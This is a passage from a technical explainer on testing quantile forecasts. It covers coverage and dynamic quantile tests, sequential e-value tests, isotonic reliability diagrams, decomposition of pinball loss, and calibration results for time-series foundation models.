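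Engle and Manganelli applied the dynamic quantile test to daily returns on General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500, holding back the last 500 days for testing. One of their models raises the value-at-risk after every exceedance and lowers it slightly after each day without one. At the 1% level, losses on the S&P 500 exceeded the model's forecasts on 6 days, where 5 were expected, yet the test rejected the model (p = 0.0035). It also rejected the model for the other two assets.

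With so few exceedances, these p-values are rough. The regressions included the previous four days' hits. In a 500-day record with five exceedances, a single pair on consecutive days raises the statistic above 16.8, the critical value at the 1% level. Yet a correct forecast has about an 18% chance of producing two exceedances within four days of each other somewhere in the record. It is safer to simulate thousands of records in which every day has a 1% chance of an exceedance, and to use as the p-value the share of records whose statistic is at least as large as the one found.

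### Mincer–Zarnowitz regression for quantiles

A hit doesn't depend on how far the outcome was from the forecast. Another kind of regression uses the outcomes themselves and estimates how large a correction the forecasts need. In 1969 the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed regressing outcomes on forecasts of the mean. If the forecasts are right on average at every predicted level, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. For quantile forecasts, quantile regression at level τ takes the place of ordinary regression:

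τ quantile of the outcome = a + b × forecast.

The test checks whether the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, jointly. Suppose the utility estimates an intercept of −1,000 megawatts and a slope of 1.2. A forecast of 5,000 megawatts then needs no correction, but a forecast of 8,000 should have been 8,600, and one of 4,000 should have been 3,800. These forecasts are too low at predicted peaks and too high at predicted troughs.

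The regression can also help when nobody has stated the quantile level. Guler, Ng and Xiao (2014), in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Aysmmetric Loss Functions*, used it to infer which errors forecasters tried hardest to avoid. They concluded that a computer manufacturer treated forecasting too low as about four times as bad as forecasting too high, and that the Federal Reserve treated forecasting growth too high as about 1.5 times as bad as forecasting it too low. If the loss is proportional to the size of the error, these ratios correspond to quantile levels of 0.8 and 0.4. A forecast that looks biased as a median may therefore be a reasonable forecast of another quantile.

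Fitting a straight line can miss a curved pattern of errors. If forecasts are too low at both extremes and too high in the middle, the best-fitting line may still have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, proposed a test that doesn't assume a line. It sorts the days by predicted value and keeps a running total of the number of exceedances minus the number expected. The test statistic is the total's largest distance from zero, divided by √(nτ(1 − τ)), and its critical value at the 5% level is 2.24.

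This generality can make the test less powerful against a specific fault, so if you suspect a fault at peaks, it is better to test for it directly. In the example with 10 exceedances on predicted peaks, the running total is back at zero after the 200 lower days and ends at 7.5, which is 2.18 after scaling. Unless the total moves further from zero than that along the way, the test doesn't reject, whereas the regression with a peak indicator rejected easily.

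### How much data is enough?

A test's power, its chance of detecting a given fault, is low at extreme quantile levels because exceedances are rare. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation for a bank whose supposed 99% quantile of losses is really the 97% quantile, so losses exceed the forecast three times as often as they should. The test detects this only 65% of the time with one year of daily data, and about 90% of the time with two years. If losses are normally distributed, the bank's reported risk is about 20% too low.

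The next table shows about how many independent observations a two-sided test at the 5% level needs for an 80% chance of detecting each of three faults. The figures use the normal approximation to the binomial distribution.

| Quantile level | Twice as many exceedances as intended | One and a half times as many | Half as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 320 | 240 |
| 95% | 190 | 670 | 500 |
| 99% | 980 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
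| 99.9% | 9,900 | 36,000 | 26,000 |

A utility with daily forecasts can detect a doubled exceedance rate in about three months for the 90% quantile, but needs nearly three years for the 99% quantile. Each group of days tested separately needs the same number of forecasts, so if predicted peaks make up a fifth of the year, testing them takes five times as long.

Passing the test therefore doesn't show that coverage is right. If the utility had found 19 exceedances instead of 20, the Kupiec statistic would have been 3.09 and the forecasts would have passed. But the test would also have accepted any true exceedance rate from about 4.8% to 11.3%. At the upper end, shortages would be more than twice as frequent as planned. Reporting this range, a 95% confidence interval, is much more informative than reporting that the forecasts passed.

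With very long records, the test can reject forecasts over differences that few users would care about. If 100,000 independent outcomes give a coverage of 94.8% for a 95% quantile, the difference is only 0.2 percentage points, but it is 2.9 standard errors and the test rejects the forecasts.

Coverage tests also don't measure how informative a forecast is, which is a matter for tests on the separate components of a score.

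### Forecasts that share their errors

The binomial standard error assumes that exceedances are independent, but forecasts for several days ahead violate this assumption even when they are correct. Suppose the utility forecasts three days ahead. When it issues Thursday's forecast on Monday, it doesn't know that a heatwave will arrive on Tuesday. The heatwave can cause exceedances on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and no forecaster with the same information could have prevented this cluster.

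If the correlation between exceedances is 0.4 one day apart and 0.2 two days apart, the variance of the count rises by a factor of 1 + 2 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 2.2. The utility's 20 exceedances are then only 1.47 standard deviations above the mean, so the difference is no longer significant.

Christoffersen's independence test would wrongly reject these three-day-ahead forecasts, because it counts any dependence between hits on consecutive days as a fault. The dynamic quantile test still works if it uses only variables known on the day of the forecast, which limits past hits to those from at least three days earlier, and if its standard errors allow for the overlap between forecasts. Dimitriadis and Puke use such standard errors in their own tests. A simpler method is to split the record into three series, each containing every third day, so that the forecasts within a series don't overlap. One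 can then test each series separately and reject the forecasts only if at least one p-value is below a third of the usual threshold. Bröcker restricts his test to one-step-ahead forecasts.

Forecasts for different places also share errors. Suppose an agency has forecasts for 50 regions over 20 weeks, 1,000 in all. If the exceedances of any two regions in the same week have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the total count is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times as large as if the regions were independent. The 1,000 forecasts carry as much information about coverage as 93 independent ones, and the standard error of coverage for a 95% quantile is 2.3 percentage points instead of 0.7. The agency can allow for this by treating each week's share of exceedances as one observation. That leaves only 20 observations, and effectively fewer if one epidemic wave affects several weeks.

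### Several levels and tied outcomes

An agency that collects 23 quantiles could run Kupiec's test on each. If the tests were independent, a correct set of forecasts would have a 69% chance of failing at least one of them at the 5% level. The true figure is lower because the tests overlap. For example, any outcome above the 95% quantile is also above the 90% quantile. Requiring a p-value below 0.05/23, or about 0.002, keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at or below 5%. Someone who tests summer, winter, weekends and every hour of the day in search of a fault needs the same correction.

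Another option is a single test of several levels. Pearson's test, which Campbell gives as an example, counts the outcomes that fall between neighbouring quantiles and compares the counts with those expected:

Q = sum over bins of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

With k bins, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Campbell simulated a year of trading with changing volatility. The extra levels in Pearson's test helped it detect more faulty models than Kupiec's test, but both tests missed most of them. When the model assumed constant volatility, Kupiec's test at the 1% level detected the fault 25.5% of the time, and Pearson's test, with bins separated at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels, detected it 33.3% of the time. For historical simulation, which takes its quantiles from the past year's returns, the figures were 11.8% and 14.8%.

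Ties between outcomes and forecasts, which are common with counts and zeros, can also lead a test to reject a correct forecast. Suppose daily admissions to a small ward follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2. The correct 90% quantile is 4, since admissions are at or below 3 on 85.7% of days and at or below 4 on 94.7%. A correct forecast would therefore have about 13 exceedances in 250 days, rather than the 25 implied by a 10% rate. Kupiec's test compares the exceedance rate with 10%, and with 13 exceedances its statistic is 7.6, so it rejects the forecast.

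The hospital can instead use two one-sided tests to check Gneiting and Resin's condition for ties, which requires admissions to be above the quantile on at most 10% of days and at or above it on at least 10%. If it has the full forecast distribution, it can also break ties at random. In this example, it would count a day with 4 admissions as an exceedance with probability 0.52, which makes the expected exceedance rate exactly 10%.

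At night, every quantile forecast and every outcome for solar power can be zero. Coverage is then 100% at every level, so these hours should be left out before testing.

### Tests that stay valid when checked every day

The tests so far assume that you decide in advance when to run them. A utility that runs Kupiec's test every evening and raises an alarm at the first rejection will eventually reject a correct forecast. Even ten evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) therefore proposed testing forecasts with e-values, which allow continuous monitoring.

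An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. As *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains, under that hypothesis it exceeds 1/α with probability at most α, so you can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if the e-value is 20 or more.

One way to test coverage day by day is with a betting game. A critic starts with $1 and suspects that the exceedance rate of a 95% quantile is 10% instead of 5%. Every day she multiplies her money by 0.10/0.05 = 2 if there is an exceedance and by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947 if there isn't. If the forecasts are correct, the expected factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so she can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, however long she plays. She can therefore check her balance every evening and reject the forecasts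 as soon as it reaches $20.

The critic who suspects a rate of 10% would end with $4.20 after 20 exceedances in 250 days, and would need 23 exceedances to end with at least $20. Had she guessed the observed rate of 8% in advance, she would have $7.50, which is still too little to reject. Kupiec's test did reject the same record, because it doesn't correct for repeated checks.

She can do better by using information known in advance. Suppose she bets only on the 50 days with the highest predicted demand, again suspecting a rate of 10%. If 10 of those days have exceedances, her money grows to $118 and she rejects the forecasts. *Bet on Features* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with audits that take features into account when testing conditional quantile forecasts and that remain valid at any time.

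According to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), a rising e-value marks a period of miscalibration, while a falling one suggests either that the forecasts are calibrated or that the type of miscalibration has changed. If the utility's forecasts are miscalibrated only during heatwaves, the e-value will grow during each heatwave and shrink slowly in between.

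Most of the recent work is on financial risk. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) notes that the threshold of 1/α often makes the tests very conservative, which means they reject correct forecasts less often than the stated level allows and need more evidence to detect faulty ones. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, extend the method to expected shortfall, the average loss in the tail, which a count of exceedances can't measure. Their tests control false rejections at any stopping time, but the version for time series assumes a particular model of how volatility changes.

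Forecasts for more than one period ahead are harder to monitor this way. The critic must place new bets before learning the results of earlier ones, so multiplying the daily factors no longer gives a valid test. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes two remedies. One changes the rule for when to stop, and the other shrinks each e-value by a correction factor, which severely reduces the test's power.

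## How do you draw and read a reliability diagram for quantiles?

Coverage tests can show that forecasts are off by more than chance, but a plot makes it easier to see where. Forecasters use the name "reliability diagram" for two plots. A coverage plot compares observed with nominal coverage at many quantile levels. A quantile reliability diagram compares, at a single level, the predicted quantile with the quantile of the outcomes that followed such predictions. On both plots, calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

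### The coverage plot

A coverage plot has nominal coverage on the horizontal axis and observed coverage on the vertical axis, with one point for each quantile level. If the forecasts are full distributions, the curve is the cumulative distribution of the probability integral transform. Gneiting and Resin point out that this curve, unlike a histogram, doesn't require bins.

A point above the diagonal means too many outcomes fell at or below the quantile, so the quantile was too high. If the distributions are too high overall, the whole curve lies above the diagonal. If they are too narrow, the lower quantiles are too high and the upper ones too low, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it.

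Low counts often equal the quantile exactly. For such data, Wolffram (2025) recommends in *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time* coverage plots that show both the share of outcomes strictly below the quantile and the share at or below it. For the small ward in the previous section, a bar between the two shares would run from 86% to 95%. The forecast passes because the bar crosses the 90% mark.

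Forecasters also draw the plot for prediction intervals. In early 2021, an ensemble that took the median of several teams' forecasts predicted weekly COVID-19 cases in Germany four weeks ahead. Wolffram reports that over twelve weeks, its 50% intervals contained 25% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 75%. Both points lie well below the diagonal, but they don't show whether the cases that missed the intervals were above or below them. Twelve weeks is also a short record. Even if the weeks were independent, calibrated 50% intervals would contain three or fewer of the twelve outcomes 7% of the time.

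### The quantile reliability diagram

A reliability diagram for the 90% quantile has the forecast on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows the estimated value that 90% of outcomes stayed at or below when the forecast was that size. Both axes use the outcome's unit, so the curve's vertical distance from the diagonal is the correction the forecast needed. If the curve is at 8,600 megawatts where the forecast is 8,000, the forecast should have been 600 megawatts higher.

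On a coverage plot, a point above the diagonal therefore means that the forecast quantile is too high, whereas on a quantile reliability diagram it means that the quantile is too low.

A forecast can be perfect on the coverage plot and poor on the quantile reliability diagram. Gneiting and Resin illustrate this with an "unfocused" forecaster. She knows μ, the predictable part of the outcome, like the informed forecaster of the earlier sections. But each day she mixes the correct distribution, N(μ, 1), in equal parts with a copy shifted by 1.5, and tosses a coin to decide whether the shift is up or down. Her coverage is right at every level because the upward and downward shifts cancel. Yet when her median forecast is 2, the median outcome is 1.3, and 75% of outcomes fall at or below the forecast instead of 50%. When her median forecast is −2, the median outcome is −1.3. Her high forecasts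 are too high because about 95% of her forecasts of 2 come from days with an upward shift.

A quantile reliability diagram covers only one quantile level. It also groups days only by the forecast, so opposite errors in winter and summer can cancel if the predicted values are the same. A forecast can lie on the diagonal without being informative. For example, a climatological forecaster, who issues the same quantile every day, gets a single point on the diagonal. A small histogram of the forecasts along the horizontal axis, which Gneiting and Resin include, makes such a constant forecast easy to spot.

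They recommend starting with the coverage plot, since a forecast that is calibrated conditional on its own value must also have the right coverage on average. A forecast that clearly fails this check can't be conditionally calibrated, so the stricter check of conditional calibration is needed only if it passes. The stricter check adds nothing if the forecast errors are independent of the forecasts, because average and conditional calibration then coincide. But independence would require the errors to have the same distribution at predicted peaks and predicted troughs.

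### Isotonic regression by hand

Real forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so there is usually only one outcome for each predicted value. To estimate a quantile, we have to pool neighboring forecasts. Isotonic regression does this by fitting the best curve that never decreases, assuming only that the quantile of the outcomes doesn't fall as the forecast rises. The standard method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which the table applies to six median forecasts.

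| Median forecast | Outcome | Recalibrated forecast | Pinball loss before | Pinball loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 20 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 18 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 31 | 31 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 38 | 38 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 46 | 45 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 44 | 45 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | | | 3.08 | 0.50 |

1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and start with the outcomes as the recalibrated values: 22, 18, 31, 38, 46, 44.
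2. Look for neighbors in the wrong order. The 22 comes before a lower value, 18, so pool the two and replace both with their median, 20.
3. Do the same with 46 and 44, which gives 45 for both.
4. Check again, because a pooled value may now be out of order with its neighbors. Here the values are 20, 20, 31, 38, 45, 45, which never decrease, so the algorithm stops.

Any number from 18 to 22 is a median of the first pool. Using the midpoint is a convention, and any other number in that range gives the same loss.

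The diagram is a plot of the recalibrated values against the forecasts, with straight lines joining the points. The curve is 10 above the diagonal at a forecast of 10 and 15 below it at a forecast of 60, so the lowest forecast was too low and the highest too high.

The diagram for another quantile level uses the τ quantile of each pool instead of the median. Extreme levels require more data. In a pool of fewer than ten outcomes, the 90% quantile is the largest outcome.

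No other non-decreasing set of recalibrated values has a lower average pinball loss on these data, and Gneiting and Resin note that this holds for every other consistent loss in common use. Where the true curve falls, isotonic regression draws a flat stretch instead, because its fit can't decrease. A long flat stretch is still a sign of trouble, since higher forecasts there didn't go with higher outcomes.

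### Splitting the pinball loss into three parts

The same calculation shows how much of the loss comes from poor calibration. It needs three averages:

- The original forecasts have a mean loss of 3.08.
- The recalibrated forecasts have a mean loss of 0.50.
- A constant forecast of 34.5, the median of all six outcomes, has a mean loss of 4.75.

The differences between them give the parts:

- miscalibration = 3.08 − 0.50 = 2.58
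- discrimination = 4.75 − 0.50 = 4.25
- uncertainty = 4.75

mean pinball loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty = 2.58 − 4.25 + 4.75 = 3.08.

Uncertainty is the loss of the best constant forecast. It depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for all forecasters who predict the same series. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts reduce the loss compared with that constant. With isotonic regression, it depends only on the order of the forecasts, so doubling all six forecasts would leave it at 4.25. Miscalibration is how much lower the forecaster's loss would have been if she had known the recalibrated values and issued them instead.

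Miscalibration has an unconditional part and a conditional part. In the example, four of the six outcomes fell at or below the forecast, where three would be ideal. Lowering every forecast by 2 corrects this, leaving two outcomes above their forecasts, two below and two equal, but it reduces the loss only from 3.08 to 2.75. This reduction of 0.33 is the unconditional miscalibration. The other 2.25 is conditional, and no constant adjustment can remove it, because the low forecasts are too low and the high ones are too high.

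The skill relative to the best constant forecast is discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. Here it is (4.25 − 2.58)/4.75, or 35%. (Gneiting and Resin's quantile score is twice the pinball loss, so their published components are double those defined here. Skill is unaffected.)

The split also explains the puzzle in the forecasts of stock-market losses, where the model with the lowest pinball loss failed a calibration test and the model with the highest passed. Dimitriadis and Puke report these components for the 1% quantile of daily returns, with an uncertainty of 5.58 for all three models:

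| Model | Mean loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses price movements within the day | 4.02 | 0.27 | 1.83 |
| GARCH | 4.09 | 0.15 | 1.64 |
| Historical simulation | 5.11 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The model that uses price movements within the day is the worst calibrated, but it discriminates more than three times as well as historical simulation. Recalibration could lower its loss by at most 0.27, to 3.75, but could lower the loss of historical simulation only to 5.04, because the past year's returns contain little information about which days will be dangerous.

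### Why hand-chosen bins mislead

An older way to draw a reliability diagram is to divide the forecasts into bins and plot one point per bin. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) argued that these diagrams are unstable because they depend on arbitrary choices of bins. For probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, such as rain, they proposed using isotonic regression instead. Gneiting and Resin extended the method to quantiles.

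The six median forecasts show how much the bins matter. The table shows the results of recalibrating these forecasts in five ways. The methods that use bins take the median outcome in each bin.

| Recalibration | Loss afterwards | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins of three | 1.75 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Three bins of two | 1.08 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Six bins of one | 0 | 3.08 | 4.75 |
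| Isotonic regression | 0.50 | 2.58 | 4.25 |
| Straight line | 1.46 | 1.62 | 3.29 |

The measured miscalibration more than doubles when the number of bins increases from two to six, although the forecasts and outcomes stay the same. With two bins, the diagram has points at (20, 22) and (50, 44), and the large errors at 10 and 60 almost disappear. With six bins, every recalibrated forecast equals its outcome, so the whole loss counts as miscalibration and the split is uninformative. A forecaster could therefore look well calibrated just by choosing wide bins.

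Binning can also change which forecast the components describe. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that for probability forecasts, the usual binned decomposition is exact only for a coarser forecast that replaces each original value with its bin's average. It suggests isotonic regression as a way to avoid bins.

Isotonic regression determines its groups, here {10, 20}, {30}, {40} and {50, 60}, from the data, so two analysts with the same record will get the same diagram. It also guarantees that miscalibration and discrimination are never negative, which other recalibration methods may not.

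### Consistency bands

Isotonic regression can indicate miscalibration where there is none. Suppose the six forecasts had been followed by 12, 19, 31, 38, 52 and 59. Three outcomes are above their forecasts and three are below, all by 1 or 2, so nothing suggests a fault. But the outcomes are already in increasing order, so the algorithm pools nothing and the recalibrated values equal the outcomes. The entire loss of 0.75 counts as miscalibration. Estimated miscalibration is almost always above zero, even for a correct forecast, so it has to be compared with what chance would produce.

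A consistency band shows how far from the diagonal the curve of a calibrated forecast could plausibly lie. Gneiting and Resin construct one from the forecast errors:

1. Subtract each forecast from its outcome, and shift all the errors by a constant so that the forecasts have the right coverage on average.
2. Draw errors at random, with replacement, and add one to each forecast to create an artificial set of outcomes.
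3. Apply isotonic regression to the artificial outcomes.
4. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000. At each forecast value, the middle 90% of the curves form the 90% band.

The same artificial records can be used to test calibration. If 970 of 999 artificial records have a miscalibration no larger than the real record's, the p-value is 1 − 970/1000 = 0.03. This test is a better way to judge calibration than checking whether the curve leaves the band, because the band applies to each forecast value separately. A calibrated forecast's curve has a 10% chance of being outside the band at any given value, and a higher chance of being outside it somewhere.

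Gneiting and Resin call this method crude because it assumes that the errors are independent of the forecasts. Forecasts of electricity demand and epidemics often violate this assumption because their errors are larger when the predicted level is high. Mixing errors from all levels then makes the band too narrow at predicted peaks and too wide at predicted troughs, so a harmless deviation at a peak may look like a fault. Drawing errors only from days with similar forecasts would reduce the problem, but it requires more data.

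If the full forecast distributions are available, we can draw the artificial outcomes from them instead. But the band is then valid only if the whole distribution is correct. A forecaster with perfect medians but distributions that are too narrow would get a band that is too narrow, and her medians might wrongly appear miscalibrated.

Drawing errors one at a time also ignores any dependence between days. If a heatwave causes a week of similar errors, the real curve will vary more than the artificial ones, so the band will be too narrow. Drawing blocks of consecutive errors is a common remedy in time-series work.

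### Testing whether two forecasters differ

A band applies to one forecaster at a time. To compare two, we need to test whether their difference in miscalibration or discrimination is larger than chance would explain. The Diebold–Mariano test does this for the total loss, and Dimitriadis and Puke developed similar tests for the components.

Their tests recalibrate with a straight line instead of isotonic regression. For quantiles, this is the Mincer–Zarnowitz quantile regression from the previous section. For the six median forecasts, the best line is 17.5 + 0.45 × forecast, which raises the forecast of 10 to 22 and lowers the forecast of 60 to 44.5. This leads to the same diagnosis as isotonic regression, but the estimated loss from miscalibration is smaller.

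Researchers disagree about whether to fit a line or an isotonic curve, which is required to be non-decreasing. Gneiting and Resin argue that this requirement prevents overfitting. Dimitriadis and Puke object that isotonic regression is still prone to overfitting, and that its behavior in large samples is poorly understood for time series. The example in which all of the loss counted as miscalibration supports the objection about overfitting for short records. But a line can miss a fault that appears only at the highest forecasts, so it makes sense to draw the isotonic curve even if the test uses the line.

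The tests have to account for sampling error in both the average loss and the fitted line. The distribution of the test statistic also depends on whether the true component is zero, which is unknown. Dimitriadis and Puke adjust the p-values for this, but the adjusted tests may reject too rarely.

The tests can still detect differences that a comparison of total losses misses. Dimitriadis and Puke compared professional forecasters of US inflation with a survey of consumers. The two groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals discriminated significantly better, even though the difference in total scores was usually not significant. These were forecasts of the mean, but the method also covers quantiles.

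### Inflation, energy and COVID-19

The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecasts as fan charts, whose bands come from full forecast distributions. Gneiting and Resin checked the forecasts made up to six quarters ahead for 59 quarters, from the third quarter of 2005 to the first quarter of 2020.

For forecasts one quarter ahead, the coverage plot lay partly outside its 90% band, but the reliability diagram for the 75% quantile showed only minor deviations. At horizons of four quarters or more, the deviations were much larger and skill was negative. Miscalibration generally grew with the horizon, while discrimination shrank. Gneiting and Resin conclude that the forecasts were informative for at most three quarters.

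Negative skill means miscalibration exceeded discrimination, and a forecast with some discrimination may still be useful after recalibration. The benchmark is also hard to beat, because it is the 75% quantile of inflation over the same 59 quarters, which the Bank couldn't have known in advance. Forecasts for several quarters ahead overlap, which weakens the evidence.

The example also shows the benefit of requiring the curve to be non-decreasing. An earlier analysis by Pohle, which didn't require this, found that discrimination rose again at the two longest horizons. Gneiting and Resin attribute this to recalibration curves that fell as the forecast rose. It is hard to see why inflation should be lower when the Bank's forecast is higher, so the extra discrimination was probably an artifact.

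*Model diagnostics and forecast evaluation for quantiles* (Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues, 2023) reviews the same tools and applies them to forecasts from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 and the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It treats the quantile reliability diagram as a stronger check than coverage and uses pinball loss to rank forecasts.

The energy competition asked for 99 quantiles of each outcome and the hub for up to 23, so a reliability diagram for every level is impractical. A coverage plot can show all levels at once, and separate reliability diagrams for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles usually show how calibration depends on the forecast.

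Epidemic data also cover places of very different sizes. If one diagram includes every US state, its right-hand side consists mostly of forecasts for California, Texas and other large states, whether their epidemics are rising or falling. Miscalibration there may therefore come from forecasts for large states rather than forecasts at peaks. Dividing by population, or drawing a diagram for each state, separates the two. Logarithmic axes make small states easier to see but don't solve this problem, because the algorithm still pools the same forecasts.

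### Single-number calibration errors

Many papers reduce the diagram to one number. The simplest is the average coverage error, the average vertical distance between the coverage plot and the diagonal. Chung et al. and Lettner et al. both reported it when comparing ways of training models. Like estimated miscalibration, it is above zero even for a correct forecast. For example, with 100 independent days, the coverage of a correct median forecast differs from 50% by about 4 percentage points on average.

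Coverage error, miscalibration and pinball loss can also lead to opposite conclusions. Lowering the six median forecasts by 2 eliminates their coverage error but only reduces their miscalibration from 2.58 to 2.25. The constant forecast of 34.5 has no coverage error and no miscalibration, yet its pinball loss is more than 50% higher than that of the original forecasts.

Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, tested this on a larger scale with 13 metrics and 26 data sets. Many of the metrics conflicted on whether the same recalibration had helped, and some led to contradictory conclusions. Wibbeke and colleagues warn that researchers could pick whichever metric makes their method look successful.

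Some of this conflict is expected. Wibbeke and colleagues define calibration to include accurate predictions, so the 13 metrics include the CRPS and the interval score, which also reward sharpness. A metric that rewards only coverage should disagree with these two scores whenever a forecast gains coverage by becoming less informative.

Wibbeke and colleagues consider two metrics the most dependable. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) groups forecasts by their predicted standard deviation and compares it with the actual size of the errors in each group. It doesn't check quantiles directly, so a distribution with the right standard deviation and the wrong shape can pass. The other is the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), for which lower is better:

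CWC = width × (1 + e^(η × shortfall)) if coverage is below nominal, and CWC = width otherwise.

Here width is the average width of the intervals divided by the range of the outcomes, shortfall is nominal minus observed coverage, and the user chooses η. If η is 50 and the width is 0.2, the CWC for a 90% interval is 0.20 at 90% coverage, 0.53 at 89% and 29.9 at 80%. If η is 10, the CWC at 80% coverage is only 0.74, so the ranking can depend on the choice of η.

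A worse flaw in the formula is that an interval of zero width has a CWC of 0, the best possible value, even if it never contains the outcome. Someone who knows that forecasts will be ranked by CWC can therefore win by submitting worthless zero-width intervals. The interval score doesn't have this problem, because it adds the penalty for misses to the width instead of multiplying the two.

Even a sound measure of calibration can mislead when used alone. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) examined published image classifiers, which are AI models that assign probabilities to what a picture shows. Some improvements in calibration came with a drastic decline in overall predictive performance, which calibration errors alone would not have shown. Isotonic regression recalibrated the classifiers better overall than binning did, and joining its steps with straight lines improved the predictions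 further without making calibration worse.

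## How can coverage be right on average and wrong at peaks and troughs?

Suppose a utility sorts a year of 90% quantile forecasts by size and splits them into two equal halves. Demand exceeded the forecast on 4% of days in the lower half and 16% of days in the higher half. The overall exceedance rate is (4% + 16%)/2 = 10%, as intended, but exceedances are four times as frequent at predicted peaks as at predicted troughs.

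This can happen if the utility adds the same margin every day. Suppose it forecasts the 90% quantile by adding 500 megawatts to its median forecast, and the errors of the median are normal with a standard deviation of 286 megawatts in the lower half of forecasts and 503 in the higher half. The correct margins would be 366 and 644 megawatts, so the forecast quantile is 134 megawatts too high at predicted troughs and 144 too low at predicted peaks.

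Over 250 days, there would be 5 exceedances in the lower half and 20 in the higher half. Kupiec's test would not reject the forecasts, because the total of 25 is exactly the expected number, but a regression of exceedances on an indicator for the higher half would reject them.

The smaller a group is, the worse its coverage can be without affecting the average. If predicted peaks make up a tenth of all days, demand could exceed the 90% quantile on every one of them and on no other day, and average coverage would still be right. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's 95% intervals might be wrong for every patient under 25 if coverage is high enough among older patients to make up for it.

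### Pooled, by-step and conditional error

Errors can also cancel between forecasts for different times ahead. If the coverage of a 90% quantile is 95% for tomorrow and 85% for the day after, it is 90% for the two together. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) defines three calibration errors that differ in how much cancellation they allow:

- The pooled error is the distance between observed and nominal coverage over all forecast steps together.
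- The by-step error measures this distance separately for each step, such as each hour ahead, and then averages the distances.
- The conditional error also separates the forecasts at each step by their predicted value before averaging.

All three errors are averages over the nine quantile levels from 10% to 90%. For the single level in the two-day example, the pooled error is 0 and the by-step error is 5 percentage points. The utility's case has only one step, so the pooled and by-step errors are both 0. The conditional error is 6 points, because coverage is 96% in one half and 84% in the other.

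The pooled error is at most the by-step error, which is at most the conditional error, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. The horizon gap is the by-step error minus the pooled error, and it shows how much error cancels between steps. The conditioning gap is the conditional error minus the by-step error, and it shows how much error cancels between high and low predictions.

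### Fourteen models on 55 data sets

Time-series foundation models are AI models trained on many series so that they can forecast a new one without retraining. The study tested 14 of them on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark that includes energy, traffic, weather, finance, health and sales data. Hourly and daily versions of the same data count as separate configurations. The table shows six of the models, with figures in percentage points.

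| Model | Pooled error | By-step error | Conditional error | Conditioning gap, less chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 1.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 0.8 |
| Sundial-Base | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 0.9 |

Moirai-Large had the lowest pooled error of all 14 models. TimesFM-2.5 had a pooled error about 50% higher, but their conditional errors were almost the same. The by-step error was larger than the pooled error for 98% of model-dataset pairs, and 40% larger on average.

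Part of each gap is noise, because the researchers estimate how coverage depends on the predicted value with isotonic regression, which finds some pattern even in random data. To measure this effect, they randomly swapped complete records of hits and misses between series in the same data set. This keeps the coverage at every step the same but breaks any link between coverage and predicted value. They repeated this 999 times and subtracted the average remaining gap from the measured one. Chance accounts for roughly half of the conditioning gap for Moirai-Large and TiRex, and most of it for TimesFM-2.5.

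The conditioning gap was still significant at the 5% level for 65% of the 686 pairs the researchers could test, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The horizon gap, which they tested by resampling whole series, was significant for 82%. The conditioning gap persisted with more data. After subtracting chance, it was 2.4 points in data sets with at least 1,000 forecast windows, which was larger than in the smaller ones.

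A high predicted value may mean that a series is at a peak, or only that its values are generally large. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after rescaling each forecast by the mean and standard deviation of the series' recent values. The average conditioning gap fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points, so differences in size between series don't explain most of the gap.

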